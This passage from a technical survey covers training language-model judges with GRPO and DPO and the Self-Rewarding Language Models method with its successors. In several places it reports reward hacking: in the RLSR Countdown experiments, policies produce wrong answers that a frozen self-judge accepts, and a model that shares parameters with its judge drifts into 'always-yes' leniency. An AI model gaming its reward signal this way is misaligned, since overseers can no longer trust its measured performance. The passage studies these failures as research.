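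Suppose a judge compares two answers to the ball question. Answer A is "9.8 m/s² downwards", and answer B is a fluent paragraph that argues for zero. The label is A. The judge writes four judgements, and GRPO computes their advantages in the usual way:

| Reasoning in the judgement | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity acts on the ball throughout its flight | A | 1 | +1 |
| The ball stops at the top, so its acceleration is zero | B | 0 | −1 |
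| B gives a fuller explanation | B | 0 | −1 |
| A is shorter and easier to read | A | 1 | +1 |

Training reinforces the first and last judgements equally, although the last is right by luck. A judge that prefers short answers loses reward only on pairs where the longer answer is better, so the training data must contain enough of those pairs. A wrong label does more damage, because the judge then gets reward for bad reasoning and loses it for good reasoning.

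Judges may also favour whichever answer comes first. Whitehouse and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders, and in one version they rewarded it only if it was right both times. On one set of questions with checkable answers, this raised the share of pairs that an 8-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. A pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately, did better, at 53.8%. It was rewarded when it gave the better answer the higher score.

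GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the reward, so some changes to the reward have no effect. Raychev and colleagues doubled the reward for correct verdicts when their judge was usually right in both orders, but the doubling applied to every correct verdict in the group, so the advantages stayed the same.

Reinforcement learning has generally worked better than the other two methods. The story judge reached 60.7% with filtered fine-tuning and 83.2% with GRPO. The gain over preference training is smaller. Whitehouse and colleagues used PPE, a large test, to compare J1 with an earlier judge trained by DPO on the same pairs. With 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 59.8% and the earlier judge 54.1%. With 70 billion, they scored 69.6% and 67.9%.

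### DeepSeek-GRM, J1, Think-J and RISE

DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for judging each request, uses them to criticise the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek first trained it with filtered fine-tuning on 186,000 judgements, mixed with about a million general examples. They then used GRPO on 237,000 items, rewarding the judge when it gave the best answer the highest score. It averaged 69.9 across four sets of test results. Adding up the scores from 32 runs raised this to 71.0, and using a second model to discard the less reliable half of the runs raised it to 72.8. GPT-4o scored 71.3.

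On questions with checkable answers, DeepSeek-GRM was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a classical reward model that the same team trained on compatible data. When DeepSeek-GRM was given the reference answer, its accuracy rose to 91.6%, so its main weakness on these questions was evidently in working out the correct answers.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, started with far less data. They selected 707 of 10,000 labelled pairs, choosing varied ones that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote judgements for these pairs, and fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the judgements raised its RewardBench score from 68.8 to 76.5. The researchers then compared DPO with GRPO. For DPO, a separate critic model argued for whichever verdict the judge had not reached, so that every pair had a right judgement and a wrong one. GRPO worked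 slightly better, with the Llama judge scoring 84.1 against 83.2 for DPO.

The advantage of Huang and colleagues' judge over a classical reward model depended on the starting model. With the same training data, the judge scored 85.3 and the reward model 77.3 when both started from Qwen2.5-7B, but the scores were 84.1 and 83.9 when both started from Llama 3 8B.

The RISE judge combines filtered fine-tuning with DPO. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders and kept the judgements only if both verdicts were right. This filter excludes any judge that always picks the first answer, though random guesses would still pass a quarter of the time. They also balanced the pairs so that the better answer was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. They used the pairs that GPT-4o got wrong for DPO. Fine-tuning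 alone scored 87.7 on RewardBench, barely above the 87.0 scored by the standard chat version of the same model. DPO on that chat version reached 91.8, and fine-tuning followed by DPO reached 92.7.

All four judges have a RewardBench score:

| Judge | Starting model | Data for judge training | Method | RewardBench, untrained | RewardBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma 2 27B | 186,000 judgements, 237,000 labelled items | Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | – | 86.0 |
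| J1 | Llama 3.3 70B | 22,000 synthetic pairs | GRPO | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| Think-J | Qwen2.5 32B | 9,800 examples | Fine-tuning, then DPO or GRPO | 86.5 | 90.5 |
| RISE | Qwen2.5 32B | 20,000 examples, 20,000 pairs | Filtered fine-tuning, then DPO | 87.0 | 92.7 |

Training clearly helps, but the table doesn't show which method works best, because the starting models and data differ. J1's score is also somewhat inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of their judge to report.

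### Accuracy and cost of reasoning

A judge can also benefit from general training in reasoning. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used small Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a "thinking" phase. They compared thinking with several ways of helping a judge that answers immediately. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over RewardBench's four categories:

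| Set-up | Accuracy | Compute relative to a plain verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the instructions | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Thinking added 10.5 points for less than twice the computation. Seven examples added 4.5 points but took more than eight times the computation, because the judge has to reread them for every pair. The compute figures understate the waiting time because they count arithmetic operations, and a model can read many words at once but has to write them one at a time.

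Most of the gain came from hard chat and reasoning questions. On safety, rubrics scored 95.3% and thinking 87.7%, probably because safety judgements depend on a specific policy that the rubric spells out. Model size also mattered. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right less than half the time on hard chat and safety, even with thinking.

Prompting a model to reason doesn't always raise its score. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 68.8 to 58.8 and barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's.

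### What the judging benchmarks measure

RewardBench tests judges on about 3,000 pairs of answers covering ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, and random guessing scores about 50%. In most of RewardBench 2, its 2025 successor, the judge picks the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Whitehouse and colleagues used its 350 pairs of answers by GPT-4o and required the judge to choose correctly with the answers in either order, so random guessing scores about 25%. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score in their 2025 comparison, 68.9%, followed by OpenAI's o1-mini with 64.2% and J1 with 60.0%. On RewardBench, J1 scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, 93.3% to 90.6%. Judges built on the much stronger models of late 2026 have probably passed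 these scores.

Results also depend on the set-up. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek measured 84.9% for DeepSeek-R1 on a sample of 300 RewardBench pairs, nearly six points below Whitehouse and colleagues' figure. A difference of a point or two between judges from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one judge is better.

### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

A judge that is accurate on a benchmark's fixed answers may be unreliable on the answers that a policy writes after a thousand updates, because the policy's answers change as it learns. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although a consistent bias, such as a preference for answers that begin with a compliment, does more harm in training than scattered mistakes.

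One small experiment, with a single policy, suggests that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test carries over to training. Yu and colleagues used the RISE judge and GPT-4o, which is less accurate than RISE on RewardBench, to choose training pairs for the same policy. The policy's score on AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, rose from 7.20 to 7.60 with RISE and to 7.40 with GPT-4o.

Raychev and colleagues tested this much more thoroughly and mostly found the opposite. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its verdicts as labels to train smaller judges. Some of these reasoned before giving a verdict and were trained with GRPO, while others gave only a verdict and were trained with ordinary fine-tuning. At every size, the reasoning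 judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories.

Each judge then trained a policy. The policy wrote two new stories for every prompt, the judge picked the better one, and DPO updated the policy. The gold evaluator compared stories from different stages of training and gave each stage an Elo rating. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating. Its lead averaged 126 points across all eight, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. Five of the eight leads were statistically clear, though the calculation leaves out variation between repeated training runs.

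The same thing happened with two versions of one reasoning judge. It agreed with 79.2% of the gold labels after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

These results don't show that reasoning makes a judge a worse source of reward. The two groups of judges were also trained by different methods, and the gold evaluator was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have shared the verdict-only judges' biases. It also missed an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's policy at its peak began with the same line. When a different, larger model compared the best stories from two of the settings, those from the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got higher-rated policies from reasoning judges on general requests.

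## Self-Rewarding Language Models: the 2024 method and results

In most of the methods described so far, the judge stays the same while the policy changes. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a single model as both policy and judge, so that training that improved its answers might also improve its judgements.

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, wanted to remove a limit they saw in RLHF. A frozen reward model can only be as good as the human comparisons it was trained on, and it improves only if people label more data. In a conference talk, they added that people find answers harder to compare as they get longer and need more expertise to follow. They argue that a policy with superhuman abilities would need better feedback than people can give. Their experiments don't test this, because the model they trained was weaker than the best models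 of its time and people could still judge its answers.

The researchers also hoped that as a model got better at following instructions, it would get better at grading answers too, because a request to grade an answer is itself an instruction.

### Teaching one model to answer and judge

The starting point, $M_0$, was Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The training data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked answers. Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 opening requests in English, each with its top-ranked answer, as examples of how to respond.

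They also needed examples of how to judge, but Open Assistant has only rankings, with no scores or written reasons. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on the 3,200 answers alone and had it write judgements of the ranked answers. They kept the judgements whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking, which is the filtered fine-tuning described in the previous section. Many answers had received a 4, so they discarded some of those judgements to balance the scores. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

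Fine-tuning $M_0$ on both sets produced $M_1$. The copy of $M_0$ trained only on the 3,200 answers served as the baseline in later comparisons. The paper calls $M_1$ "iteration 1", although it was trained without self-rewarding, so the paper's three iterations include only two rounds of self-rewarding.

### One round of the loop

Each round has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples, and filters remove unsuitable or repetitive ones.
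2. The policy, at first $M_1$, writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model judges each answer three times, and the average of the three scores is the answer's reward.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards become a preference pair. If the two rewards are equal, the prompt produces no pair.
5. DPO trains $M_1$ on the pairs, and the result is $M_2$.

$M_2$ then answers a new set of prompts and judges its own answers, and DPO on the resulting preference pairs produces $M_3$. The first round used about 5,000 prompts and yielded 3,964 pairs. The second used about 15,000 prompts and yielded 6,942 pairs.

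This procedure, called iterative DPO, collects new pairs from the current policy after every round. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed set, so the policy keeps learning from answers an older model wrote. Xu and colleagues introduced iterative DPO in 2023 with a fixed external reward model, which Yuan and colleagues replaced with the policy's own judgements.

The judging is easier to organise than in direct RLAIF because the model does all of it between rounds. With four answers per prompt and three judgements per answer, it makes about 60,000 judgements in the first round and 180,000 in the second. But the rewards stay fixed within a round, since $M_1$ produces every label used to train $M_2$, and the judge changes only twice in the experiment.

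The method also relied on other models. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, had been trained on over a million human annotations. Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 200 training steps and used Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to compare each copy's answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous copy. They used these comparisons to decide when to stop each round. This probably gave some protection against reward hacking, because they could end a round when an outside judge no longer found the answers improving.

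### The five-point prompt

The instructions for judging tell the model to add up points:

| Point | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete |
| 2 | It covers a substantial part of the question |
| 3 | It deals with the basic elements of the question in a useful way |
| 4 | It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised |
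| 5 | It fits the question perfectly, contains nothing irrelevant and shows expert knowledge |

The model must justify the total in up to 100 words and then give the score. In one training example, the question is "Who are you?" and the respondent admits to being a human pretending to be an assistant. The answer receives one point for relevance and none for the other four conditions.

None of the conditions explicitly requires the answer to be true. A fluent, well-organised explanation that wrongly claims a ball has zero acceleration at its highest point could earn four points from a judge that doesn't detect the mistake.

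Yuan and colleagues first tried an older five-point prompt, in which the judge chose one of five descriptions, one for each score. They tested this prompt and the additive one on the baseline model by checking how often the model's scores put two answers in the same order as the human ranking. The orders matched 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt and 26.6% with the older one. They think the additive prompt works better because it breaks the judgement into smaller questions.

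Guessing would be right about half the time, so a lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain the 26.6%. Ties are one likely cause. If the measure counts them as errors, a judge that gives nearly every answer a 4 will do very badly even if it doesn't prefer worse answers. Ties can't be the whole explanation, though, because the older prompt's scores also had a slightly negative correlation with the human rankings (−0.18, compared with 0.25 for the additive prompt). Whatever the cause, changing only the wording of the instructions made the same model useless as a source of reward.

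### From scores to a training pair

Suppose the model writes four letters to the friend who wants to retrain as a nurse, and scores each one three times:

| Letter | Scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | Preferred answer |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | None |
| C | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 | None |
| D | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | Rejected answer |

The training example consists of the prompt, letter A as the preferred answer and letter D as the rejected one. DPO doesn't use the scores, so averages of 5 and 1 would produce the same training example.

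Before training, neither letter's log-probability has changed, so the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.69$. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If training raises the log-probability of A by 4 and lowers that of D by 6, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times 10) = 0.31$.

Taking the highest and lowest of several noisy averages can produce a preference where there is no real difference. Suppose all four letters are equally good and every judgement is equally likely to be a 4 or a 5. The four averages would all be equal only 4% of the time, and the other 96% of the time the method would create a pair with an arbitrary winner.

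An example in the published version by Yuan and colleagues shows how little the winning and losing answers can differ. Both answers to a request for tips on taking better photos with a smartphone give the same eight tips in almost the same words, with two in a different order. The winner ends with a paragraph advising the reader to practise, while the loser gives slightly more detail about lighting. It is hard to see why either answer is better.

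The scores also seem to have become less informative, since about 79% of the prompts yielded a pair in the first round but only 46% in the second. The stated reason for dropping a pair is a tie between the highest and lowest scores, so $M_2$ apparently gave all four answers the same average for about half of the prompts. Unreadable judgements may account for some of the loss.

### How much the answers improved

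Yuan and colleagues evaluated the answers mainly with GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compared the policy's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is how often it preferred the policy's answer. On another 256 prompts, it compared the policy's answers with the baseline's in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, it graded each answer out of 10.

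| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Wins and losses against baseline, GPT-4 | Wins and losses against baseline, people | MT-Bench | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | – | 6.85 | – |
| $M_1$ | 9.94% | 30.5%, 30.9% | 28%, 46% | 6.78 | 1,092 |
| $M_2$ | 15.38% | 49.2%, 14.5% | 56%, 20% | 7.01 | 1,552 |
| $M_3$ | 20.44% | 62.5%, 9.8% | 66%, 18% | 7.25 | 2,552 |

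Each round of self-rewarding improved the model by these measures. In direct comparisons, $M_2$ beat $M_1$ on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and $M_3$ beat $M_2$ on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. $M_3$ had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%).

The published version adds a fourth iteration, which raised the win rate to 22.97%. The three rounds of self-rewarding added 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, and Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to stop with further rounds.

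The human evaluation used 50 of the 256 prompts. Three raters compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them, and the majority decided. They preferred $M_3$ to the baseline on 33 prompts and the baseline on 9, a difference too large to put down to chance. They preferred the baseline to $M_1$ on 23 prompts and $M_1$ on 14, although GPT-4 had rated the two almost equal. With so few prompts, that difference could easily be chance. The raters were the researchers themselves, so even blind ratings are weaker evidence than ratings from outsiders.

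Gains were smaller in subjects where an answer can be right or wrong. On the MT-Bench questions about mathematics, coding and reasoning, the average score rose from 3.93 for the baseline to 4.17 for $M_3$, while the average on the other questions rose from 8.60 to 9.10. The reasoning score alone fell from 5.30 to 4.80. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They also note that few of the Open Assistant prompts require reasoning.

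Tests with known answers need no judge, so they provide an independent check. Self-rewarding training from $M_1$ to $M_3$ lowered scores on seven of the nine tests. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on the factual questions in Natural Questions. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 69.3% and 69.4%. Yuan and colleagues describe these abilities as mostly maintained, which is fair for a method aimed at helpfulness, but most of the scores fell. Some of the tests take the most probable option as the model's choice, so they may not reflect how well it answers when it writes freely.

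### How much of the gain was length

The average answer more than doubled in length between $M_1$ and $M_3$. GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, and the version of AlpacaEval 2.0 used here did not correct for that, so some of the rise in win rate may have come from length.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by asking models to answer in as much detail as possible. This instruction alone raised the win rate of GPT-4 0613, the version that $M_3$ had beaten, from 15.8% to 23.2%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which started at about the same level as $M_1$, the win rate rose from 9.2% to 12.8%. $M_3$ gained 10.5 points over $M_1$, so greater length probably explains only part of the gain. This comparison is rough, because $M_3$'s answers may have lengthened more than GPT-3.5's.

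The comparison with GPT-4 0613 is much less reliable because that model's answers averaged 1,140 characters, less than half the length of $M_3$'s. When Dubois and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate win rates for answers of equal length, GPT-4 0613's win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Its low place on the original leaderboard was therefore largely due to its short answers.

A later experiment suggests that self-rewarding can help without making answers much longer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a rerun of the method on Llama 3 8B with one change, a rule that favours shorter answers when scores are close. Over four rounds, the length-corrected win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5%, while the average answer length rose only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters. GPT-4 was again the evaluator, so the gain could still reflect other biases that GPT-4 might share with the policy's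 own judgements.

### Whether the model became a better judge

In the 2024 paper, Yuan and colleagues claim that the model's judging improves along with its answers, so each round starts with better rewards than the last. They tested this by comparing the model's scores with human rankings of held-out Open Assistant answers. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that the model's scores put in the same order as the human ranking. Exact order is the share of prompts for which the whole ranking matches. The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

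| Model | New training data | Pairwise accuracy | Exact order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,200 answers | 65.1% | 10.1% | 0.253 |
| $M_1$ | 3,200 answers and 1,630 judgements | 78.7% | 13.1% | 0.279 |
| $M_2$ | Pairs judged by $M_1$ | 80.4% | 14.3% | 0.331 |
| $M_3$ | Pairs judged by $M_2$ | 81.7% | 14.3% | 0.349 |

Pairwise accuracy rose by 16.6 points. The judging examples, which depend on human rankings, added 13.6 of those points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added the other 3.0. The test set probably contains about 500 pairs, so 3.0 points is roughly 15 pairs, and some of that gain could be chance.

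Rank correlation, unlike pairwise accuracy, rose more with self-rewarding (0.070) than with the judging examples (0.026). Ties may again explain the difference. The judging examples contained fewer 4s than the baseline tended to give, so $M_1$ probably gave fewer ties. If a tie counts as an error, even breaking ties at random would raise pairwise accuracy, because half of the guesses would be right. Accuracy may therefore overstate what the judging examples taught the model, and the evidence for some improvement through self-rewarding is stronger than the three-point gain in accuracy suggests.

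It is less clear why self-rewarding should improve judging. The DPO pairs contain answers to ordinary requests and no judgements, so training does not directly reward good judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judges better because it has become better at following instructions in general. The test of judging used answers written by people, whereas during training the model judges its own answers, which are more alike and change from round to round.

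The improvement in judging did not reappear in the Llama 3 rerun. The model agreed with human rankings on 63.2% of Open Assistant pairs before the first round, and on 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5% after the four rounds. Its answers improved substantially over those rounds, so a model's answers can get better for several rounds without any lasting improvement in its judging. This result supports using the method to train policies, but it removes the reason to expect continual improvement.

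Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a more serious problem in the small model Mistral 7B. Besides writing judgements, a model trained with DPO implicitly ranks two answers by how much training has raised the probability of each. On the pairs it has just learned from, this ranking usually matches the training labels, which came from the previous model's judgements. After each round, however, the new model's written judgements disagreed with the implicit ranking on 48 to 50% of those pairs, so successive versions of the judge agreed with each other hardly more often than they would by chance. A 70-billion-parameter model probably judges more consistently, but Yuan and colleagues did not report this check.

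Later methods train the judge directly. In *J-Zero* (2026), for example, a judge that adapts every round improved by 1.34 points on a test of judging.

### What the loop needed, and the limits the researchers state

Yuan and colleagues also tested the method without the 1,630 judging examples. The model often failed to give a score in the right format, and most of the scores it did give were 4s, so the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The resulting policies still beat the baseline, but they were far behind $M_2$ and $M_3$, and the gap grew in the second round.

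The other experiment replaced DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on answers that the model had given a perfect score. Adding 11,254 such answers made no difference. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. The policy evidently needed training on rejected answers as well. The judges in the previous section similarly gained more from preference training than from filtered fine-tuning.

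Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested one model in one setting and did not establish how the effect depends on model size or the number of training rounds. They say the growth in response length needs more study, and that using one language model for rewards and another for evaluation may require deeper analysis than they gave. They also leave open whether reward hacking can occur in the loop and under what conditions.

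"Self-Rewarding Language Models" does not evaluate safety either, and nothing in its five-point prompt rewards a model for refusing a dangerous request. The paper suggests adding a safety judgement to the loop so that later versions of the model might catch problems that earlier ones missed. That would work only if the model's judging improves from round to round.

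## Repeated self-judging: later methods, ceilings and collapse

The gains Yuan and colleagues measured were already shrinking by the third round of self-rewarding. A model can keep improving this way only while its judgements contain something that its answers don't yet reflect. Later researchers have tried to keep the judgements useful by training the judge as well, judging smaller pieces of an answer, or giving doubtful verdicts less weight. Others have dropped written judgements and instead reward a model for agreeing with itself or being confident.

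### When checking is easier than producing

Self-judging makes the most sense when an answer is easier to check than to find. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 19 from 2, 3 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that 7 × 3 − 2 = 19 is easy.

Yuda Song and colleagues formalised this idea in the 2024 paper *Mind the Gap*. Their generation-verification gap is the average improvement in a model's answers when the model's own verdicts decide which ones to keep. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

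$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and, when judging its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 75% of the answers it accepts are right, so training on them could raise its accuracy by up to 35 points. If it also accepted 90% of its wrong answers, only 40% of the accepted answers would be right, and there would be nothing to gain. This may well happen with a model that answers that a ball has zero acceleration at its highest point, because it will probably make the same mistake when it checks the answer.

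The same arithmetic suggests a ceiling. Suppose the policy learns to write exactly the answers its judge accepts, and 75% of them are right. A second round with the same judge won't remove the 25% that are wrong, provided the judge's verdict on a given answer never changes. Further progress needs a better judge or different answers.

Audrey Huang and colleagues describe another limit in the 2024 paper *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They treat self-improvement as sharpening, in which a model uses its own judgement, without outside information, to shift probability towards the best answers it can already write. The simplest form of sharpening needs coverage, meaning that the starting model must give good answers a reasonable probability. If a right answer comes up once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain it, so the judge can rarely pick it. Their analysis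 leaves open the possibility that reinforcement learning may partly avoid this problem by exploring new answers during training.

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, tested whether a model could improve by judging its own answers, using a method called RLSR. Qwen2.5-7B solved Countdown puzzles, and a frozen copy of the same model judged the solutions without seeing a reference answer. With three of the four judging prompts, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its measured reward increasingly exceeded its true score. With the fourth, most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as one trained with a rule checker.

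Simonds and colleagues then had the model write practice problems in integration, solve them and judge the solutions. Its score on a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest, rose by eight points to 43% and then stopped rising. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than two problems. They attribute the plateau to the frozen judge, which fits the ceiling described above.

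Their best evidence that checking can be easier comes from an experiment with a different judge. GPT-4o scored 42% on the exam, yet a policy trained with it as the judge improved from 50% to 67%. The policy was still improving when the team stopped training to save money.

### Training the judge along with the policy

If a fixed judge limits how much a model can improve, one remedy is to train the judge too. Yuan and colleagues hoped this would happen as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trains the judge explicitly by having the same model answer, judge its answers and judge its judgements.

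The model, Llama 3 8B, writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each one 11 times. The researchers pick the answer whose scores vary most. The model then compares its judgements of that answer in pairs, in both orders, to choose the one that applies the five-point scoring prompt more accurately. If one judgement gives a letter a 2 because it doesn't account for the paragraph about lost income, and another accounts for it and gives a 4, the second should win. The best and worst judgements form a DPO pair, which the researchers add to the usual pairs of answers.

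After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the Llama 3 rerun of plain self-rewarding described in the previous section. A policy trained from the same Llama model with a strong external reward model reached 38.8%. The extra step seems to help, but oddly, the lead over plain self-rewarding grew from only 0.6 points after the third round to 4.0 after the fourth, even though the researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. A test with 805 prompts can easily produce differences of a point or two by chance.

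The model alone determines which judgement is better, so the same error can affect all three roles. The meta-judge also favoured longer judgements, and the researchers had to discard pairs in which the winning judgement was too long.

Moonshot also used a model to judge its own answers when it trained Kimi K2, a large open-weight model released in 2025. According to the company's technical report, K2 used rubrics to compare pairs of its own answers to open-ended requests. Moonshot kept updating this critic during training with results from tasks that have checkable answers. The hope is that learning to recognise a correct proof or program also makes the model better at judging a letter, for which no such check exists.

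### Judging one step at a time

A single score for a long mathematical solution gives little guidance about where the solution went wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the model judge each step instead. The model writes six candidates for each next step and compares them in pairs. The candidates with the most and fewest wins become a DPO pair, and the solution continues from the winner. If all six tie, the model goes back a step.

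They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models for three rounds and compared the method with plain self-rewarding. The averages below cover six mathematics tests, and MATH is one of the larger tests among them:

| Model and method | Average before | Average after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 51.9 | 53.1 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3 | 55.7 | 69.5 | 73.3 |
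| 72B, whole answers | 57.1 | 55.8 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9 | 60.6 | 75.6 | 76.6 |

The averages exaggerate the differences because two small competition tests, with 30 and 40 problems, count as much as the larger tests. About four-fifths of the 72B model's gain with single-step judging comes from eight extra problems on those two tests. Six problems on the same tests account for the 72B model's drop in the last round of plain self-rewarding. On MATH, single-step judging has a clear advantage for the 7B model and a small one for the 72B model.

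The method also starts with a lot of outside supervision. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on PRM800K, a public collection of labelled solution steps, to find good and bad steps. They then used OpenAI's o1, a much stronger reasoning model, to write the judgements that taught the Qwen models to judge. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from training on o1's judgements.

### Using disagreement as a warning

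*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between successive versions of the model to detect pairs in which neither answer is really better, like the two lists of photography tips in the previous section. The current and previous versions rank the same answers, and if the rankings differ, training gives the labels less weight.

CREAM does this by mixing each label with its opposite. Let $h$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, so that $\sigma(h)$ is the probability the policy implicitly gives to the first answer being better. With a consistency rate $C$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

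$$-C \log \sigma(h) - (1-C)\log \sigma(-h),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(h) = C$. At $C = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, which always rewards pushing the two answers further apart. At 0.8 the push stops once the implied probability reaches 80%, and at 0.5 the policy learns to treat the answers as equal.

Wang and colleagues worked with small models and did not trust them to write judgements, so they used the implicit ranking described in the previous section. In their experiments with Llama 3, plain self-rewarding lowered four of five test scores between the second model and the third, while CREAM raised all five.

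Zhou and colleagues tried to remove the disagreement they had found between a model's written judgements and its implicit ranking. At each training step, their method computes a preference probability from each and penalises the difference. An extra term rewards confident predictions, because otherwise the model could avoid the penalty by assigning every pair a probability of 50%. DPO then trains only on pairs where the written judgement and the implicit ranking agree. With Mistral 7B, they report a 14% improvement in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

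Checking whether two versions of a model agree helps find noise, but both versions can share a bias. If both prefer the fluent paragraph that argues for zero acceleration, they agree perfectly and the label keeps its full weight. Training a model's two rankings to agree could even hide an error that their disagreement would have revealed.

### When the judge learns to accept everything

In most of these methods, the judge stays fixed during each round of training. Dash and colleagues instead used one set of parameters both to write answers and to check them against a checklist, so both abilities changed during training. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge comes to accept nearly every item on every checklist.

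They give two reasons for it. First, the answers a model most easily writes are often the ones it is most likely to overrate. Second, when the policy and the judge share parameters, the model can increase its reward by judging more leniently as well as by changing its answers, whereas a policy with a separate judge can only change its answers. The training objective doesn't distinguish between the two, and leniency may be easier to learn.

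Their remedy, Soft-SVeRL, trains the judge on labelled examples and on its own recent verdicts when repeated judgements mostly agree. It also penalises "yes" votes on checklist items where the votes were split and the answer failed overall. With three votes per item, the labelled examples and the penalty gave a score of 75.6% after 100 steps. Adding recent verdicts raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%.

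That is a gain of three points over the starting model. Separate, larger judges produced policies that scored 84.2% and 85.0%, but those policies were trained for 500 steps. When the researchers used the starting model as a separate judge, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps, neither collapsing nor improving. A frozen judge can prevent this collapse, but it can't supply judging ability that the model lacks.

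### Rewards from votes and from confidence

Some methods get a reward from the policy without asking it to judge anything. In majority voting, the policy answers a question several times, and the most common final answer becomes the reference. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The best-known example is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. Other methods use confidence rewards, which are higher when the policy assigns high probabilities to the words it writes or concentrates its probability on a few possible next words.

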